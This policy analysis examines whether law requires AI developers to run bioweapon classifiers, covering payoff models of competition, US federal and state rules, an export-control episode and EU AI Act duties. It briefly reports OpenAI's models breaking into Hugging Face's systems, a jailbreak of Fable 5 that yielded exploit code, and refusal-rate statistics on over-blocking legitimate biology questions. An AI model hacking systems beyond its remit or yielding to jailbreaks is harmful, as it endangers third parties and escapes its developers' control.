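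Anthropic also has commitments that depend on what competitors do, and these mostly raise its safety standards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Other commitments concern models capable enough to automate AI research. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay its own model until it does at least as well. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone, it will hold itself to its industry-wide standard, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

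Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose, so a careless rival can still make its position easier to defend. If it uses this argument, called a marginal risk analysis, it must publish a comparison of its safeguards with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this procedure does not mention lowering a safeguard, but the same argument would work about as well for weakening the safeguards on an existing model as for releasing a new model with weak ones.

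| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers in the 2026 document | Promises to keep them at least as robust as its first system | Mentions them only as monitoring tools after launch |
| Standard for biological safeguards | Maintain or improve current protections | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| Effect of a rival's weak safeguards | May help to justify going ahead | May justify lower safeguards, on three conditions (2025 framework) |
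| Who handles changes | Board decides after consulting the Trust | Company lawyers manage the process; two board-level bodies oversee material changes |
| When the public learns of changes | By the day they take effect | Within 30 days afterwards |

### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two companies gains by removing its classifier whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept theirs. He also calls the problem a negative externality, meaning a cost that falls on outsiders. The distinction matters because companies have a reason to agree on a standard and police it if removal hurts them, but not if it hurts only the public.

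The numbers in this example are invented. Companies A and B each spend $10 billion a year on running their models. Classifiers account for 5% of that, so a company that removes them saves $500 million a year but raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack by one in a thousand. An attack would cost each company $300 billion, whichever model the attacker used, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. If one company removes its classifiers, both companies therefore expect to lose an additional $300 million a year from attacks.

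The table shows each company's yearly result in millions of dollars, compared with a world in which both keep their classifiers.

| Classifier costs 5% | B keeps | B removes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −300, B: +200 |
| **A removes** | A: +200, B: −300 | A: −100, B: −100 |

If B keeps its classifier, A gains $200 million by removing its own. If B removes its classifier, A loses $300 million by keeping its own but only $100 million by removing it. A is better off removing its classifier in both cases, and so is B. If both do so, each ends up $100 million worse off than if both had kept their classifiers.

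Now suppose that classifiers cost 1%, so that removing one saves $100 million.

| Classifier costs 1% | B keeps | B removes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −300, B: −200 |
| **A removes** | A: −200, B: −300 | A: −500, B: −500 |

A now does $200 million better by keeping its classifier, whatever B does. The dilemma has disappeared, and neither company needs a law to make it keep its classifier. The fall in computing costs matters because, in this example, a law would be needed at Amodei's figure of close to 5% in some models but not at Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for one large model.

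More generally, let *s* be the yearly saving and *h* the expected yearly loss that one removal causes each company. A company does better by removing its classifier if *s* > *h*, and both regret the result if *s* < 2*h*. The two-company dilemma therefore exists only when *h* < *s* < 2*h*, which in this example means a classifier costing between 3% and 6% of spending. (With *n* companies the upper limit becomes *nh*, so the dilemma covers a wider range of costs in a more crowded industry.)

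Above that limit, the companies are content to have no classifiers, and only the public loses. If an attack did $5 trillion of damage, each company that removed its classifiers would cost the public an expected $5 billion a year, ten times what the company saved. An industry agreement would not help, because the companies would not want one.

### What happens after the first removal

The example also treats the two removals as equally dangerous, though the second is probably less dangerous because an attacker needs only one unprotected model. If the second removal instead added a fifth as much risk, it would raise each company's expected losses by $60 million a year. With classifiers at 1%, A would still prefer to keep its classifier as long as B kept its own. But if B had already removed its classifier, A would lose $300 million by keeping its own and $260 million by removing it.

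Two outcomes are now stable: both companies have classifiers, or neither does, although both would prefer to have them. The industry can move from the first outcome to the second if just one company removes its classifiers, or if its rival wrongly believes it has. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases would let it respond to a rival in roughly this way. Cheap classifiers therefore make removal less tempting but don't rule it out, and a law could do a lot of good merely by preventing the first removal.

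### When self-interest is enough

A company's own expected loss from an attack depends on the damages it would pay, the harm to its reputation and the number of customers it would lose. The next table uses the same invented $10 billion in spending but counts only the company's own losses. It shows how much removing the classifier must raise the yearly chance of an attack before keeping it costs the company less.

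| Company's loss if an attack happens | Classifier costs 5% | Classifier costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $300 billion | 1 in 600 | 1 in 3,000 |

Nobody knows the true increase in risk, so each company has to rely on its own guess. Executives who think AI adds little to the danger will guess a number near zero and see no reason to pay for a classifier. The companies most likely to remove one are therefore those that take the threat least seriously, and a voluntary system gives them the last word. (They could be right. Amodei allows some chance that people who are sceptical of these risks are.)

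Company size matters less than one might expect, because a small developer has less to lose in a catastrophe but also saves less by dropping its classifier. The incentive to keep the classifier depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the saving. It looks weakest for a company that has a large computing bill and is close to failure, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage an attack does.

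Customers can change a company's decision in either direction. Suppose hospitals and government departments would cancel contracts worth $200 million a year in profit if a company removed its classifier. In the 5% example, the company would then lose $500 million from removing its own classifier instead of $300 million, which would eliminate its gain. But classifiers also drive customers away, because they block legitimate biology work. In the 1% example, a company would be tempted to remove its classifier if that won back business from researchers worth more than $200 million a year, even though the saving on computing was too small to matter.

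### How companies have relaxed their safeguards

The documented changes fit that last possibility better than they fit Amodei's account. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's classifier in August 2026 to reduce false positives. This may have raised Anthropic's computing costs, because Fable 5 began answering questions that a weaker model had previously handled. The company had already addressed the cost of its classifiers by designing cheaper ones.

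Trusted access lets a company recover some of the business that a classifier drives away while leaving the classifier in place for everyone else. Anthropic changed its policy in October 2024 to allow this. Under the new policy, the safeguards on a product open to the general public had to withstand intensive attempts to break them, but for sufficiently trusted users the company could rely on access controls and monitoring.

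OpenAI has built a product on the same principle. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI committed to giving advanced biological capabilities to institutions with a suitable mission, expertise, governance and safeguards. It introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug development, in April 2026, with customers including Amgen and Moderna. The latest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, came out on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, with no additional training. The two differ in which questions they answer and who may use them.

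On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and Astra refused 29.2%. GPT-Rosalind-6 also answered more questions correctly, 78.3% against 63.3%, when graders gave no credit for refusals. Since the two products have identical parameters, OpenAI must have changed something else, but Infobae does not report whether it was a classifier, the model's instructions or both. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

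OpenAI made its specialist product more cautious as the underlying model improved. The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8% of the same questions, so the refusal rate does not show a company steadily loosening its safeguards to win customers. OpenAI also left the eligibility rules unchanged. An organisation must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and control over who has access. A qualified person must review the model's output before staff rely on it for experiments, publications or other important decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists this vetting, which it calls "trust-based access", among the product's safeguards.

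Vetting works as a safeguard only while the vetted group stays small and well chosen. A company could substantially weaken its protection without changing its public classifier, by approving more and more customers for exemptions. Anthropic's promise about robustness might not prevent this, because it counts exemptions for trusted users among the protections it has promised to maintain.

### Evidence for and against Amodei's fear

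The clearest support for Amodei comes from his own company, Anthropic. In 2026 it weakened its general commitment and said the reason was what competitors were likely to do, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma would. Yet in the same document, it still did not make its promise on classifiers depend on competitors. Cost may explain the difference. Pausing a whole model could lose a company its place in the market, but it can afford a classifier that adds 1% to its computing bill even if competitors don't run one.

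OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 suggests that companies will accept much larger burdens when they feel threatened. In July its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, said the company had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

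A company willing to accept a 20% overhead for monitoring would not obviously refuse 1% or 5% for a classifier. But these measures followed a public embarrassment and concerned hacking by the company's own models. They fit the payoff tables fairly well, since an incident raises the losses that executives expect from the next one. They are weaker evidence about biological misuse, where the aim is to have protection in place before any disaster happens.

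None of these cases involves a company dropping a biological classifier to save money. But they come from only two companies, and Anthropic's classifiers have been running for just over a year and a half. Amodei was predicting the effect of competition over time, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

Outsiders might also not notice if a company removed or weakened its classifier. If the company raised the score at which the classifier blocks an answer, most users would see only a few more answers to questions about biology. Anthropic's reporting rules offer some protection, but they can work slowly. The gap on its contractor platforms began in May 2025 and became public in August 2026. Amodei suggests evaluation by outside bodies as a partial remedy. If evaluators regularly tested the classifiers in use, they could catch a weakening much sooner, and each company would have more reason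 to believe that its rivals had kept theirs.

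## Does any law in the United States require a classifier?

No federal statute requires an AI developer to run a bioweapon classifier, and neither do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that promises a classifier in its framework could face a fine for not running one. A developer that promises only "appropriate" safeguards remains mostly free to choose which ones. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models after learning of a way around the safeguards on one of them, but those safeguards concerned hacking.

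### Federal law on AI and biology

As of 16 November 2026, Congress had not enacted any law giving the government broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service also found no overarching US law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program. That program covers only certain pathogens and toxins, not an AI model that explains how to grow one of those pathogens.

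In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research. It applies to researchers who plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational research. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing software that could design new agents, unless the research involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. The policy therefore generally does not cover a company that builds a model, though it may cover a scientist who uses the model's design in the laboratory.

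The nucleic acid screening policy of 5 November applies when someone orders DNA. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check that customers and the sequences they order are legitimate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and the tests. The policy partly achieves the mandatory screening that Amodei supports, but the purchasing rule does not cover buyers without federal funding.

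This policy doesn't require classifiers either. The Congressional Research Service explains that the duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on the developers of AI models. DNA screening can't fully replace a classifier. NIST has warned that current screening tools might miss new sequences designed by AI, and screening doesn't stop an attacker who already has a pathogen from getting advice on growing or releasing it.

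### The executive order and the accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, which the White House published in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

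The order has little bearing on bioweapon classifiers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was poor at hacking would presumably not be covered. The order also bars reading the framework as authority to require a licence or approval before release. All its binding instructions are to federal officials. The part on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and does not target developers.

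Outsiders also cannot easily tell what the participating companies have agreed to. On 9 September, more than a month after the deadline, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September mentions biology. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to run internal controls, have a team check that they work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

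In the first layer, the companies agreed to controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas including biosecurity, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Monitoring what a model can do is different from blocking a user's request. A company could arguably meet this commitment by testing its model on pathogen biology and reporting the results to its board, without running a classifier.

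The accord may be more useful for companies that already have classifiers, because an outside evaluator who checks whether the controls work as intended might notice a weakened classifier. But the accord does not specify a common auditor or a testing method, so one company's audit could be much more demanding than another's. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

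### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

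Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

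The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that would slow a new regulation.

Neither ground includes a duty to have safeguards, but a weakness in them seems to have prompted the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no details and said the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

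The government gave a broader reason. According to S&P Global, Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, said the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The two accounts are compatible, because the danger of distributing Fable 5 depends on how well its safeguards hold. But the letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't obviously explain why Mythos 5 was included, so officials were probably also worried about the underlying model.

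The jailbreak probably did not justify withdrawing the models. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. The company had an interest in saying so, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also produced more false positives on routine coding. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick's letter of that date recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right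 to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

This arrangement works a little like a duty to keep a safeguard. If Anthropic switched off the new classifier, the department could argue that the company was no longer addressing security risks and threaten to take the models offline again. But the detailed terms are secret, and Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The arrangement also binds only Anthropic. OpenAI faced milder pressure. At the government's request, it initially released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers.

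The department could try the same approach if someone found a serious bypass of a bioweapon classifier, since the ground about emerging technologies is not limited to hacking. It is unclear whether the approach is lawful. Mayer Brown's lawyers call it novel in two respects. The department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. And in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power now.

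An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the related problem that each of a model's answers is plainly released to a user, but the letter restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled item among their answers. Lawfare was more favourable and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, has asked a court to strike the directive down.

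Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute. No such statute existed. The episode shows that the government could still do a lot without one when it was alarmed, but not that a developer has any legal duty to install a classifier before officials become alarmed.

### Three state laws with one design

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower" than the earlier bill and a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. In 2026, New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match California's law more closely. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi,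 Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its definitions and thresholds are very similar to those in the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> (DLA Piper, 2025). The main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a start-up could train a very capable model without having to write a safety framework. New York would still require it to publish a short report on each new model, with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

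| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the framework | Protocols to mitigate catastrophic risk | How the developer applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate | Mitigations, along with third-party evaluations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office can also fine developers over registration | Attorney General |
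| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* and Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) give the penalties and dates for California, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives those for Illinois.

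New York's bill follows this design and does not require developers to run a classifier. It requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects (New York State Senate, 2026). These include "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" based on the developer's own assessments, and reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate before deploying a model. The legislature did not specify which mitigations to use or how effective they must be.

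A developer probably could not write that it applies no mitigations, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. But the developer could choose measures other than a classifier, and the law gives the Attorney General no obvious way to require one.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows its scope further. The definition includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, but excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could therefore leave textbook biology unblocked without creating a catastrophic risk under the law.

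Under the law, making a model available to outsiders also does not count as deploying it if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms would therefore probably not have breached any rule about deployment. They might have breached Anthropic's framework if the company had promised in it to protect those platforms.

Developers also would not have to report every failure of a classifier. A "critical safety incident" in New York generally involves either actual harm, such as deaths after someone steals a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A tester's discovery of a universal jailbreak for biology would not count as one unless someone used the jailbreak and a catastrophe followed.

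From January 2027, large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can charge them $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not its safeguards. The office can make rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps make developers disclose whether they run bioweapon classifiers. A rule requiring them to run one would be much harder to justify under that power.

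### The duty that New York dropped

New York's original act went further. A summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists "implementing safeguards to prevent critical harm" among the duties of large developers. Critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. This duty was separate from the requirement to write and publish a safety protocol, so a developer that published an honest but weak protocol could have complied with the transparency rules and still broken the law.

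The 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the whole article. The new text has no separate duty to implement safeguards, only a statement of intent in which the legislature says that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A court might use that statement to interpret an unclear clause, but the statement alone does not create a duty that the Attorney General could enforce.

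Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the core transparency requirements survived largely intact. That may well be right, but it doesn't cover the safeguards duty, which was not a transparency requirement. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

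The removed duty required safeguards but did not specify which ones, so it would not have settled whether a developer must use a classifier. But the Attorney General could have argued that a developer's other measures were not enough, citing how little a classifier now costs to run. Under the amended law, a dispute would mainly be about what the developer wrote in its own framework.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

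California and New York both require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The duties to implement and comply let the state enforce the plans that the published framework discloses. In New York, the Attorney General can seek a penalty against a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a company's framework includes the sentence "We screen all public traffic to our most capable models with a classifier for biological weapons." If the company releases such a model without the classifier, it has failed to comply with its framework, and the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the classifier was necessary. Now suppose a rival also releases a model without a classifier, but its framework reads "We apply safeguards that are appropriate to the level of risk." To win, the Attorney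 General would have to show that the rival's other safeguards were not appropriate. That would take expert evidence about biology, jailbreaks and the model's abilities, and the rival would know far more about all three than the Attorney General.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is closer to the second example. Anthropic's promise about its classifiers is more specific, but it appears in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document. To enforce it through the compliance clause, a state would have to show that the promise was also part of the framework Anthropic published under the statute.

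Promises made outside the framework can still matter, because New York forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that said on its website that it ran a bioweapon classifier, knowing that it did not, would break this rule regardless of what its framework said. The rule does not apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest mistake about whether the classifier was working might be excused. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller ones also have a duty not to mislead but face no fine under that clause if they breach it.

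Illinois requires large developers to create, implement and publish a framework, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and from 2028 an independent auditor must check each year that they follow it. The audits are an improvement, since a state can hardly enforce a promise if it can't tell that the company has broken it. But Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose the facts and leaves investors to judge them. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own protocols. If those protocols don't mention a classifier, the auditor has no reason to fail a company that lacks one.

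These laws therefore give a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because a specific promise creates a much greater risk of a fine than a general one. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish material changes and the reasons for them. However, New York requires the framework to cover how the developer takes account of national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If the companies behind the White House accord agreed that everyone should run a bioweapon classifier, a large developer without one would at least have to explain how it had dealt with that standard.

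The fines are small compared with the cost of running a classifier. In the earlier example of two large developers, removing a classifier saved each company $100 million a year, even at the lower cost of 1%. New York's highest penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million. The law does not define a single violation, so the Attorney General might try to count several, but it would take more than 30 maximum fines to match one year's saving. For a company that size, damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

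### What the companion-chatbot laws do differently

California and New York both require a particular safeguard against suicide in their laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to act as a friend or partner. Operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and it must include referring them to crisis services. (California's law was one of more than a dozen AI laws the state enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).)

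This duty goes beyond disclosure and doesn't depend on what the operator has promised in its own policies. The operator may not offer the chatbot without a protocol, so it must deploy one and keep it in place for as long as the service runs.

The laws let operators choose the technology. But to refer users to a crisis line, an operator must first detect who needs one, and on a service with many users that requires software. A separate classifier that checks messages for signs of suicidal thinking is an obvious option, although an operator could also train the chatbot itself to respond properly.

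A legislature could write a similar rule for biological weapons, barring large developers from offering a frontier model without a protocol for detecting and blocking requests for help with such weapons. The drafting would be harder, because a bioweapon classifier's false alarms have worse consequences. A user whom a companion chatbot wrongly flags as suicidal sees an unneeded phone number and can carry on talking, but a virologist whose question is wrongly flagged doesn't get an answer. A suicide protocol can therefore respond to faint signs with little harm, whereas a legislature that required bioweapon classifiers would have to decide how many legitimate questions it was willing to see blocked.

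## Does the European Union or any other jurisdiction require one?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risk of biological attacks, but it does not require them to use a classifier. The code of practice that accompanies its AI Act lists filtering prompts and answers as one example of a suitable safeguard. A developer without a classifier would have to persuade the European Commission that its other measures were adequate, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for inadequate measures since August 2026. China comes closest to requiring filters by name, although its rules are mostly about political and other illegal content. South Korea requires risk reduction in general terms, and the United Kingdom has no law on the subject.

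### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market because of the model's wide reach or its foreseeable effects on matters such as public health and security. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

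In practice most developers can tell from their computing records whether they are covered. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the Act presumes a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and there is no revenue test, so a start-up that escapes the main duties in California could face them in Europe. (Specialised models trained on biological data are another matter. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that the Commission's guidelines appear to leave them out.)

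### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for these models. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from hackers and physical intruders. The second duty is the relevant one for bioweapon classifiers. When enforcement began, the Commission confirmed that systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

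Article 55 does not specify how developers must mitigate risks, which is why GovAI found that they have considerable discretion. But the duty continues after release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which developers must assess and mitigate risk "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", starting when the main training run begins.

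European law therefore contains both a duty to deploy and a duty to keep, but the second is a duty to keep risk low. A company that releases a model with a working classifier in March may switch the classifier off in September if it has an equally effective replacement, or if new evidence shows that the model was never dangerous. Otherwise, switching it off is a breach, even if the company complied fully in March. None of the American state laws has an equivalent, because the developer's own framework determines most of what the state can enforce.

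### Filtering is an example in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these broad duties in more detail. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's request, and signing it is voluntary. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to identifying the systemic risks that their models might pose. They must always consider four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They analyse how serious each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards if it isn't. If they cannot make the risk acceptable, they should not go ahead.

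According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares developers' policies with the Code, signatories must implement mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle", so that the remaining risk is acceptable. Measure 5.1 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that the mitigations must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, given how the developer releases the model. Its examples include monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and releasing the model in stages or only to vetted users.

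The Code therefore requires signatories to use appropriate safeguards. It recognises filtering as one such safeguard but does not require it. OpenAI's promise of "appropriate" safeguards closely follows this approach.

Developers also have considerable control over what counts as appropriate. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies with equally dangerous models could set different limits and both claim to comply. METR's template includes sample tiers, but METR warns that the Code does not prescribe them and that the safeguards listed for them may not be sufficient.

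### Why a developer might need one anyway

A developer that wanted to do without a classifier would have to address the Code's references to the "state of the art". In the *Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice.

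If a signatory released a model that could give a novice real help with a pathogen, and relied on refusal training alone, the Commission could point to Anthropic's evidence that classifiers stop most of the attacks that refusal training misses, at little cost. The company would struggle to show that its less advanced method had conclusively ruled out the risk, or that classifiers were too expensive.

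A company might more easily justify not using a classifier if it had filtered its training data thoroughly, or if it sold its model only to a few vetted laboratories, since Measure 5.1 takes into account how a developer releases its model. The case for a classifier is therefore strongest for highly capable models that anyone can use, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's main products.

This argument is untested, and its weakness is that the wording about the state of the art appears among the principles at the start of the chapter and uses "often" rather than "always". The Commission would probably use that wording to interpret "appropriate" in a dispute about a particular company, but could not easily turn it into a general rule that every developer must run a classifier.

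A developer would have a fairly weak argument that the chapter doesn't cover classifiers because it governs models and a classifier is usually separate software. The same principles tell signatories to consider the wider system in which a model operates, because other software can affect whether the safeguards work. A developer that relied on a classifier to justify a release would also struggle to argue later that the classifier was outside the Commission's oversight.

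### Signatories and everyone else

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI, which the article calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter is the one that covers biological risk, so xAI has the same commitments on biological risk as the other signatories. Meta did not sign the Code.

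Meta still has to comply with Article 55, because the duty comes from the Act. Under Article 55, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. (A harmonised standard is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once one exists, developers that follow it will be presumed to comply.) Meta could therefore submit its own account of how it assesses biological risk and why its safeguards are enough.

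Companies don't have to deploy a classifier whether or not they sign the Code, but signing has practical advantages. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. A signatory can cite a measure that the Commission has already accepted, whereas Meta has to argue from scratch that its approach is adequate. But Meta has not accepted the Code's language about the state of the art, so the Commission would have to base any argument about the state of the art on the Act's more general wording.

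For both groups, much of the work of demonstrating compliance falls to the developer. A developer in Europe would have trouble doing so if it could not explain why its model was safe without a classifier, whereas in New York the Attorney General would have to prove that a company had broken a vague promise.

### The Commission's powers

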